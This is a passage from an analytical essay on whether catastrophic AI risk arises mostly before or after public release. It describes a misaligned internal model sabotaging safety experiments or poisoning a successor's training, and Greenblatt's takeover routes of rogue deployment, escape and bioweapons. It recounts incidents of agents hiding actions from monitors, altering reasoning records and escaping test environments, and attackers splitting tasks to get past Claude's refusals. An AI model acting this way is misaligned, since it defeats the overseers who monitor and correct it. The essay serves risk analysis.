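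The figures are more useful as a record of what writers on AI risk have thought about. Of the 74 documents, 46 include at least one pre-deployment risk and 69 include at least one post-deployment risk. The most common type of risk, at 18% of those classified, is a person intentionally causing harm after deployment. An AI system intentionally causing harm before deployment accounts for less than 2%. That category would include a model that schemed against its developers during internal use, so the documents give little coverage to one of the main routes to a catastrophe inside a company.

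The 13% figure is not consistently based on any one of the three rules either. The team recorded when each document presented the risk as occurring. One of its examples of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by a coding error. Developers make the error before deployment, but an attacker might exploit it years later, so the team classified this example by the risk's origin.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same categories to reported events and places an even smaller share, only 2%, before deployment. But most of the tracked incidents are nowhere near catastrophic. The largest group involves malicious actors, mainly in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the AI systems are most commonly used to make deepfake videos. Incidents inside companies are also less likely to reach a public database. The 2% figure is therefore almost no help in judging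 where a rare and extreme event would begin.

### Earlier attempts to classify risk by timing

Slattery and colleagues adapted their timing categories from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which sorts dangerous systems into eight categories, by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and by four kinds of cause. People might make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment might make it dangerous, or it might become dangerous independently by modifying itself. A system that a tester sabotages during development belongs under "on purpose, pre-deployment", and a finished system that a hacker corrupts belongs under "on purpose, post-deployment".

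This classification goes by when a system acquired its dangerous properties, not by when anyone came to harm. One of Yampolskiy's hypothetical cases is an exception. Hackers or activists help an unsafe AI escape from a secure laboratory, where its makers were testing it with no intention of ever deploying it. He classifies this as post-deployment, although the system was never deployed and was already unsafe in the laboratory. Under the definitions used here, it would clearly be a pre-release risk.

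Yampolskiy accepted that problems can enter at both stages, but called the line between them "very blurry" for AI that improves itself. He thought it might make more sense to divide the risk from such systems into the time before and after they reach advanced capabilities. The blurry line matters more in practice now that companies use their models to build the next ones. A released model may be helping to train an unreleased one, so a single flaw can belong to both stages at once.

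The scheme does not show how large each share is. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that the scheme is meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of likelihood or potential damage.

*Astra* (2026), a later framework for assessing AI risk, divides the timeline differently, into development, deployment and usage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites two taxonomies: Yampolskiy's, which sorts risks by timing and cause, and another that sorts them by how advanced the AI is and who is acting. Chin's own seven dimensions include intent and whether a human or an AI causes the harm, but not timing.

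Chin also maps each risk as a path from hazard to event to consequence, which is more useful for dividing risk between stages. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. An analyst could record the date of each step and the points at which someone could have intervened, then calculate the share by any of the three rules.

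### Expert estimates of the split

No expert appears to have published a numerical estimate of how catastrophic risk divides between the time before release and the time after.

The survey of 272 experts covers many of the relevant dangers, but its categories don't separate the risk before release from the risk after it. The experts' average probability of catastrophic results, if nobody takes further measures, was about 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment. We can't assign the first figure to release and the second to the company's internal work, because an employee or a thief could use an unreleased model to build a weapon, and a misaligned model could do its damage after release. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", combines misuse, misalignment and accidents.

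The probabilities also cannot be added together, because the categories overlap and the researchers did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. Their threshold for a catastrophe is fairly low for this purpose, since more than $100 billion in financial losses would meet it even if nobody died. The survey's questions about who is responsible do not separate internal from external deployment, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines an "AI deployer" as one that may use a system within its own organisation or supply it to the public.

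Some people have compared the risks without giving numbers. A reader of *Beware delaying public deployment* guessed that the risk of takeover from internally deployed models is "much greater" than from released ones. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with largely benign motivations can develop dangerous ones while people are using it, and that this may soon be a larger risk than misalignment from training. That comparison would matter for an estimate of risk by origin, but it separates training from use rather than the period before release from the period after. Staff use models before release and customers use them afterwards, so misalignment that arises during use could belong to either period.

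### Why the share changes with capability

A single figure would soon go out of date, because some routes to catastrophe require more capable models than others. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a model would need to be more capable to take over directly from inside a company than to take over after a typical public release. If that is right, the share of harm before release should be close to zero for weaker models and could rise as models become more capable.

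Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak model carries no risk of inside harm, 0.2 points of risk from an inherited flaw and 0.8 from outside misuse. The pre-release share is zero by place of harm and 20% by origin. If a much stronger model carries 4 points each from inside harm and inherited flaws and 2 from outside misuse, the share is 40% by place of harm and 80% by origin. But stronger models may also be more useful to terrorists. If outside misuse carried 12 points instead of 2, the shares would be only 20% and 40%. So knowing that models will become more capable is not enough to work out whether the pre-release share will rise or fall.

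Better safeguards can change the share too. In the original example, filters that halved the risk from outside misuse would cut the total from 6 points to 5 and raise the pre-release share by origin from 67% to 80%, even though nothing inside the company had become more dangerous. A rising pre-release share can therefore reflect better safeguards at release, and a company could lower the share by weakening them.

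The pre-release share also depends on what the public can already use. Delaney and colleagues propose that a safety case for internal use should argue that the internal model poses no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available systems and other tools already do, without having to show zero risk. By this standard, an employee's misuse of an internal model adds almost no risk if the model is no better than a public chatbot, but much more if it is far ahead. The pre-release share can therefore grow when the gap between internal and public models widens, and shrink when a rival releases something just as capable.

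### Why the share changes with the period

The pre-release share also depends on how long we keep counting. Suppose a model carries 0.1 points of risk every month, both before and after release. The company keeps it internal for three months and then offers it to the public for two years. Over those 27 months, 0.3 of the 2.7 points fall before release, or 11%. If we count only the first six months, the share is 50%, and if we count only the first three, it is 100%.

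The pre-release share would be different again if it were estimated for a whole company over a year. The company may always have one model on sale and another in preparation. If each carried 0.1 points of risk a month, half the year's risk would be pre-release, even though each model spends most of its life in public use. The life of the model is the better period for judging one release decision, and the year is better for setting a company's annual safety budget.

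These periods will also change if companies start releasing models differently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with people in the field about models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant thought that a company might keep its strongest model to itself and sell cheaper models trained from it. Others pointed to pressures to release, including the need to earn money and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Twenty people are too few for a forecast, but if companies did stop releasing their strongest models, the pre-release share of those models' risk would be 100%.

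A short period also leaves out delayed harm. A count for the *AI 2027* scenario that ended in 2028 would include the loss of human control but miss the extinction in 2030. If we defined a catastrophe only by deaths, that count would put the scenario's risk at zero, even though the decisive cause had already occurred.

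## Why might most of the risk arise before release?

The strongest argument that most of the risk arises before release concerns AI systems that build other AI systems. If a model inside a company does the research that produces its successor, it may also influence the successor's goals. A catastrophe could then happen in public years later, even though its cause and the last good chance to prevent it were inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment*, the mid-2026 essay on AI takeover, makes this argument directly.

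### The successor argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A company uses an unreleased model to do its AI research with little human help.
2. The model has goals its developers did not intend, and they do not notice.
3. The successor that it builds is also misaligned, because of what the earlier model did.
4. Once a successor is capable enough to take over, people can no longer stop it.

If all four are true, a check on the successor shortly before release comes too late. The risk arises before release, and most of it would also have to be prevented before the release decision, because deciding not to release the successor could avert little of it.

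A company could try to avoid what the fourth premise describes by refusing to release any model able to take over. According to the essay, this is possible in theory but would probably fail. Such a model might appear safe in tests, and it might anticipate how people would try to stop it and outmanoeuvre them in the political struggle over its release. Competition between companies or countries would create pressure to release something so useful. Even if the company kept refusing, the model might escape or a thief might take the weights. The essay therefore recommends intervening earlier, when the company first puts a model to work on AI research.

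In the essay's example, the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, secrecy contributes to the outcome. Only the company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is advancing, while the public uses models that are months behind. The scenario makes the order of events easy to picture, but it is not evidence for the premises, because its authors chose each step. It also comes from the same group as the essay, the AI Futures Project.

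The essay applies the same reasoning to a model that serves one person or a small group. The takeover would look similar, but it would be an extreme form of insider misuse.

The argument requires all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 24%. But even if catastrophe by this route is unlikely, the route could still account for most of the total risk. For example, a 3% chance of catastrophe by this route would be most of the total if all other routes together added 2%.

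### How an internal model could take over

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described in 2025 how such a takeover might go. In his scenario, a company has handed its research to AI systems and is still trying to oversee them, but the systems write code too quickly for staff to follow. Misaligned systems could run a rogue deployment on the company's computers. They could also tamper with later training runs so that new models are loyal to them and not to the company. Staff might not have an accurate record of what code had run.

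Greenblatt described several ways AI systems could go from there to controlling the world. Systems far beyond human ability might develop decisive weapons, perhaps through nanotechnology, even if the company had forbidden it. To do this, they would divert computing power and arrange laboratory experiments with the help of an escaped copy. They might instead manipulate people into acting against their own interests, though he was unsure whether persuasion could be that powerful.

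A less capable system could escape, secure enough industry to survive without most human workers, and then kill most people with biological weapons. Securing the industry would be the difficult part, because before attacking, the AI would have to control many robots or keep some people working for it so that its electricity and computers kept running.

All of these routes are conjecture, but none requires the company to release the model. The last one does depend on the outside world, because somebody has to have built the robots, which is more likely if companies have already released capable AI. Greenblatt thought that humans could plausibly keep control during the first stage of automation, especially if companies slowed it down, but he was pessimistic about systems well beyond human ability that shared misaligned goals.

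### The company has the strongest model first

Another argument is that any new ability appears inside the company first, because a company has to train a model before it can release it. This requires no assumptions about successors. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of advanced systems to stay inside companies, possibly for as long as they are in use. They point to a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company uses AI to speed up its research and pulls further ahead. A company in that position has reason to keep its best model from competitors.

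Limited computing power gives a company another reason to favor internal use. In 2025, Greenblatt roughly guessed that OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing power for serving customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. If AI systems could do the research themselves, he expected a company to shift even more computing power to internal work, possibly leaving very little for customers.

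The argument that most of the risk arises before release, because companies have each model first, is strong only if a model could do irreversible harm soon after it gained a new ability, or if companies keep their best models to themselves for much longer than they do now. If the public gets a model six weeks later, the internal period is short compared with years of public use, and far fewer people have access during it. Stix and colleagues claim only that internal deployment could carry more risk than the systems companies have released so far, depending on how well companies govern it.

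### Do models inside the company have fewer safeguards?

The period before release would matter more if companies also protected their internal models less than their released ones. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, argued in September 2026 that this is often the case. At a briefing covered by Fortune in Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026), Chan said that models inside the companies have not necessarily been through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He suggested that switching off cyber safeguards may have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name any.

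OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that safeguards were off in the tests that led to the break-ins described earlier. But companies often remove safeguards from tests on purpose, and everyday internal use may be better protected. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and every action passed through a monitor before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the blocked decisions were dangerous, or how many dangerous decisions the monitor let through.

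People see very little of this work directly. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that a second system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 go to human reviewers. AI systems therefore do almost all of the checking, and they may not be good at it. Chan called the AI tools investigators used on the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable".

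Safeguards are therefore weaker in some tests, but it is unproven that they are weaker for internal use in general. The risk also depends on which safeguard is missing. A filter that blocks hacking requests does little to stop a model from sabotaging a safety study, but a monitor that watches the model's actions might stop it.

### How much of the research is already automated?

The successor argument depends first on AI systems doing the research. Anthropic, which has published the most detailed figures, estimates that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work,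 but it has not reached the top level, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured.

According to IT之家, Anthropic produced the figure by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorting them into categories. One copy of Claude, Anthropic's own model, then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy rated the level of automation. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

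Even if the figure is accurate, 26% of the work is not 26% of the progress. Suppose that research consists of tasks of equal length, done one after another. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all, the whole would take 74% as long, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the tasks instantly, progress would be ten times as fast, and people would spend all their time on the last tenth. The tasks that AI cannot do therefore matter more and more as automation spreads. (Claude also speeds up tasks that it does not lead, so 1.35 is no upper limit on its present effect.)

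The hardest tasks to automate may be those that need judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which a model has to make a small training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. But people had already set the goal and decided how to measure success.

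Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best by April 2026. The rise suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the scores do not show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic chose moments at which they had done badly.

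### Has AI sped up AI progress?

Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and each engineer now adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

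The effect on AI progress as a whole is smaller still. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress through such gains would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one Anthropic observed, or about fortyfold given the poll's fourfold gain. Redwood Research disputes this estimate if "uplift" means that staff effectively think and work faster. It guesses that a fivefold speedup of that kind would be enough to double progress.

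The disagreement matters greatly to the successor argument. In Anthropic's view, a company could make its staff many times more productive and still speed up progress only modestly, while in Redwood Research's view, a true fourfold productivity gain would already put Anthropic close to doubling its speed of progress. Neither calculation implies that AI has yet achieved that doubling.

Outside observers also disagree about how significant current use is. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some see the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see a more mundane change, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

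### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

A company could automate all of its AI research without achieving runaway progress, because improvements may get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes full automation from self-sustaining acceleration, which it defines as a state in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training.

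Progress accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. As a simplified example, suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that they take 12 months to double their effective number by becoming more efficient. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes 9 months, because twice as many researchers are now available. The third, if it is harder by the same factor, takes less than 7 months. If each doubling instead needed three times as much work as the one before, the second would take 18 months and the third 27.

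Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to know which case applies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds it plausible that better software alone could keep progress accelerating. One objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments, and automation does not supply more of it. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could do more with the chips it has.

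Greenblatt takes a similar view in *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and then produce perhaps four or five years' worth of progress in one year. His main reason is that companies can train models directly on small research tasks, such as getting a tiny model to learn faster. The results are easy to check, partial success is visible, and separate improvements usually add up.

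Patel doubted that this training would produce deeper ideas. He said an AI working on quick experiments might never think to look for scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as developers add data and computing power. He also asked why past progress had to wait for huge increases in computing power if cleverness was the bottleneck. Greenblatt replied that new ideas in AI research are usually shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that most of the difficulty lies in getting many small details right. He conceded that more computing power helps a lot, because it can make up for badly tuned experiments.

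GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* takes the possibility seriously. Chan and Manning wrote it with more than a dozen others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper observes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that a company could add the equivalent of millions by copying AI systems. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the paper estimates that, if nothing slows the process, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's research would take about five weeks.

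They also list things that might slow the explosion, including shortages of data and computing power and the three months or more that a large training run takes. They think it has not begun, though the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) adds that the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that take months. This is well short of the full automation that Greenblatt expects two or three years later.

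The first premise is therefore false today, at least at Anthropic, where people still set the direction and supervise the work. It could become true within a few years, but the evidence does not establish how fast progress would be if it did.

### Would the company notice a misaligned model?

The second premise is that a model has a bad goal and the company fails to find it. Models already misbehave openly, and the GovAI paper lists their cheating and disobedience among the obstacles to automation, because a company has reason not to give important work to a model that cheats. The successor argument is therefore about a model that hides its misbehavior well enough to win the company's trust.

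The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt that companies would catch a misbehaving model. Manning said the agents had tried to hide their actions and alter the records of their reasoning, and OpenAI's monitoring did not flag what they were doing. An outside victim noticed and reported the attack, but there would be no such victim if a model quietly weakened a safety experiment.

The agents concealed what they were doing while trying to cheat on an evaluation, which still falls well short of having a stable hidden goal. Patel and Greenblatt debated at length whether this kind of cheating would grow into a coordinated attempt to take over the world. A model might cheat on whatever task it has without caring what happens after the task ends. Such a model would be a bad researcher, but it would have no reason to shape its successor.

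### Would a successor inherit its builder's goals?

The third premise has the least evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* mentions that an AI system could affect later ones by poisoning their training or by sabotaging the experiments developers use to learn how to align them. A model that writes training examples or grades answers could poison training by favoring the behavior it wants. A model that sabotages experiments might make a weak safety method look effective. The company would then adopt the method, and the successor might be misaligned in a way that neither the company nor the earlier model chose.

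AI systems already do research of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

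Anthropic reported no sabotage in that project, but a misaligned model given the same job would have had an opportunity to mislead the company about how to supervise the next generation of models. Human scoring rules limit that opportunity only if they measure what the company cares about.

No published experiment appears to have traced a hidden goal from one model into a successor through research that the first model carried out. Nobody knows how to give a model exactly the goals they want, so a misaligned model would also have to solve that problem to pass its own goals to a successor. If it failed, the successor could have different goals and still be just as dangerous to people. The argument therefore requires only that the successor be misaligned because its predecessor corrupted the work, not that it inherit the predecessor's goals.

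In a footnote, the essay suggests that misaligned goals would probably survive an intelligence explosion better than good ones. One possible reason is that a misaligned model would secretly protect its goals, whereas a well-aligned one would let its developers change them. This is plausible but speculative, because such systems do not yet exist.

### Would it be too late?

The essay's reasons for the fourth premise mostly assume that the successor is already superhuman. Such a model could pass tests it ought to fail and defeat people's attempts to contain it. The argument from competition also applies to less capable models, but recent events give some evidence against it. By late September 2026, OpenAI had paused training twice in three months after its agents escaped from test environments. A company can evidently stop despite competition when the misbehavior is visible, but it is much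 less certain that it would stop for a model that seemed safe and was doing most of the company's research.

A model would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than to take over after release. There could therefore also be a period in which a misaligned successor would be dangerous if released but could still be contained, and a company that found the problem then could act. Faster progress would shorten this period, so the fourth premise is only as strong as the case for rapid automation.

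### If automation is slow or misalignment is easy to detect

Suppose AI systems take over more research tasks but progress stays near its present speed. Staff would have months to examine each generation, and the public would use earlier models long enough to expose some of their flaws. A flaw could still pass from one model to the next, so the risk would still originate before release. But people would have more chances to prevent the resulting harm later, and much of the risk would count towards both stages under the prevention rule. The company would still have the strongest model first, but its lead over public models would be smaller.

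If progress is fast but tests for misalignment become reliable, the successor argument fails at its second premise, provided that the company runs the tests before it hands over the research and acts on a bad result. The version about a small group still holds. A model that faithfully serves a few executives may have no goals that its developers did not intend, so it could pass a test for misalignment. Rapid automation would make that group more dangerous. According to GovAI's summary, an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in capability into a decisive one.

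If automation is slow and detection is good, the case that *most* of the risk arises before release is weak. Theft, insider misuse and accidents during testing would still create some risk before release. For that to be most of the total, it would have to exceed the risk from all outside use for as long as the model is public.

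## Why might most of the risk arise after release?

A released model has far more users than an internal one and is in use for longer. When Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023, a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Release also gives a model more resources, lets whole industries come to depend on it, and sometimes includes publishing its weights, which can't then be recalled.

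### The number of users

Suppose that everyone with access to a model has the same small chance, p, of using it to cause a catastrophe within a year, and that they all act independently. With n users, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p when that product is small. If p is one in a billion (all the figures here are invented), the risk from a company's 1,000 employees is one in a million. If the company then releases the model to 100 million people, the risk rises to 9.5%.

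Safeguards reduce p. If refusals, filters and account monitoring stop 99% of the attempts that would have succeeded, the risk from the public falls to about 0.1%. But this assumes that the safeguards fail separately for each user, and someone who finds a way around them can tell everyone else. If there is a 5% chance that such a trick spreads and makes the safeguards useless for the year, the risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 9.5%, or about 0.57%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the chance that the trick spreads. Improving the safeguards to stop 99.9% of attempts in a year when no trick spreads would only reduce the total to about 0.49%.

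Users also differ in how dangerous they are. Almost nobody wants to kill a million people, and few of those who do would know how. Suppose that only 100 of the 100 million users are dangerous, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of success without safeguards. The average user is as dangerous as before and the total risk is still 9.5%, but another 100 million ordinary customers would not increase it. Identity checks that turned away 90 of the 100 dangerous users would cut the risk to about 1%.

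The main weakness of the argument from numbers is that employees are not average users. They may have a stronger model with its refusals switched off, and they know how to get the most out of it. If each of 1,000 employees had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from staff would be about 0.1%. The risk from 100 million customers would be the same if each had a one in a billion chance without safeguards, and safeguards stopped 99% of attempts. With these numbers of people, most of the misuse risk comes from the public only if an employee is less than 100,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a customer behind safeguards. Nobody knows the true ratio. The calculation also leaves out misaligned models, which could do harm however few people use them.

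### What outside users have done so far

Companies have reported a great deal of misuse for spying and theft. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number. To get past Claude's refusals, they split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a security firm. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

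Espionage on this scale is a lesser harm, and governments managed it before they had AI. The campaign matters more as evidence about how many people could do serious damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working had since spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated, including people acting alone. One group of extortionists used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Attackers who targeted an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in people's homes, which, if true, would be a step towards attacking critical infrastructure.

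Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users were now distinguished by how they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill. If so, a better model could increase the number of dangerous users by giving the means to people who currently have only the motive.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often misuse occurs, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and can report only what it caught. All but one involved its weaker models. The exception was a case of illicit copying involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The stronger safeguards on models of that class may be working, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

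Anthropic justifies releasing models that attackers will use by saying that defenders need the same abilities. Its own investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. The argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, where a defender can find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, but weaker for biology. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in cyberattacks, but also that refusing dangerous biology requests harms defenders less.

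### Could outside users make a biological weapon?

A pandemic is one of the clearest ways a small group of outside users could cause mass death. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether AI would help beginners, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

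Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The difference is not significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 times.

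This trial is directly relevant to catastrophic risk, and it is mildly reassuring about beginners using 2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. Models have improved since the trial, and a trained biologist might get far more out of them than a beginner could. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out.

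Anthropic now worries that its models could help trained biologists do dangerous research. Tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled person with such work, but Anthropic says the evidence is no longer certain enough to give the same assurance about today's models. It has therefore released recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block a wide range of biology questions, including many with legitimate uses.

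Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists got around its regional restrictions to use Claude for research that could help make either medicines or weapons. Two involved work on making viruses more dangerous, which Anthropic's classifiers largely blocked on its stronger models. The company does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, or take the cases as evidence that a biological attack is imminent. The cases do show that some skilled people with access to the right laboratories want these models enough to evade the rules. The loss of assurance about what the models can do matters more to the size of the catastrophic risk than these five cases.

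### More resources and more contact with the world

Release could also help a misaligned model. Inside the company, it has to work from computers that its developer owns and can monitor. After release, customers connect it to their email, bank accounts, software and machinery. It would have more ways to acquire money and computing power, more people to manipulate, and a better chance of hiding harmful activity among millions of ordinary requests. Even *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that takeover would be easier after release.

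People outside the company can also make a model more capable than it was in testing. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of users who found that a model solved problems better when asked to reason step by step. Customers can also give a model new tools or train it further on their own data. Users also find faults that the developer missed. Years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The model a developer tests before release may therefore be weaker, and perhaps better behaved, than the one its customers eventually run.

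If takeover is easier after release, the first model capable of it might act after release, provided it is released before a more capable model can take over from inside the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs a capability score of 60 to take over after release and 70 to do so from inside the company. The company's best model gains one point a month, and the company releases each model two months after it starts using it. The model that scores 60 is then released eight months before any internal model scores 70. But if AI research speeds up and the best model gains ten points a month, an internal model scores 70 after one month, a month before the earlier model is released. An internal model would also score 70 before that release at the slower pace if the company held back each model for a year.

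The argument from resources is therefore strong while progress is steady and companies release their models quickly, but weaker under the rapid automation that the successor argument assumes. A company's internal systems are also unusually valuable to a misaligned model because, unlike customers' accounts, they hold the weights and the code for training later models. A model that misbehaved openly would probably be detected sooner in public, though one that hid its aims well might not.

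### Harms that need wide adoption

Some harms can happen only once many people rely on a model. Anderljung and colleagues note that developers offer their models for almost any purpose, so other companies can build them into many products, possibly including safety-critical ones. The danger then comes from many copies having the same flaw.

If 1,000 hospitals each had a different computer system that failed one day in every 1,000, about one hospital would have a failure on a typical day, and its neighbours could take its patients. If all the hospitals used the same model and a single flaw caused the failures, the average would still be one failure a day, but all 1,000 would fail together about once every three years. A flaw that made power, water and transport systems fail at the same time could kill many more people than the same number of separate failures.

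Dependence also makes it harder to act on a warning. If hospitals and power stations could not run without a model, withdrawing it would itself cause a disaster, so the company might keep it in service despite distrusting it.

This argument has little direct evidence, and none of the misuse described above involved a failure of this kind. For a shared flaw to cause mass death, operators would have to adopt the same model, give it control of essential functions, and get rid of their backups. Adoption usually takes years, and smaller failures during that time would give operators reasons to keep some alternatives. Copies of a model could also fail together before release, because companies run many of them internally, as Anthropic does with its 30,000 agents. After release, however, such a failure could reach essential services directly.

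Persuasion is another harm that grows with adoption, because a model can influence the public only if it can talk to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. AI moved their opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, and could win £1,000.

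The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and accurate claims were not clearly more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

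The researchers then let people give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence, both compared with an unrelated conversation. But when the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

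Most of this concerns lesser harms, such as misleading campaigns and fraud, and bears on catastrophe only indirectly, through the concentration of power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that companies could gain political influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also note that the conversations with study participants lasted a median of 14 minutes, and that it is hard to get that much attention from the public. A misaligned model could also use the same skill before release, on the employees who decide whether to trust it. That would take only a few conversations, and the effect might not have to last for months.

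### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no more control over the copies than it would over stolen ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access. A developer can lose control even if it shares the weights with only a limited group. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted them publicly.

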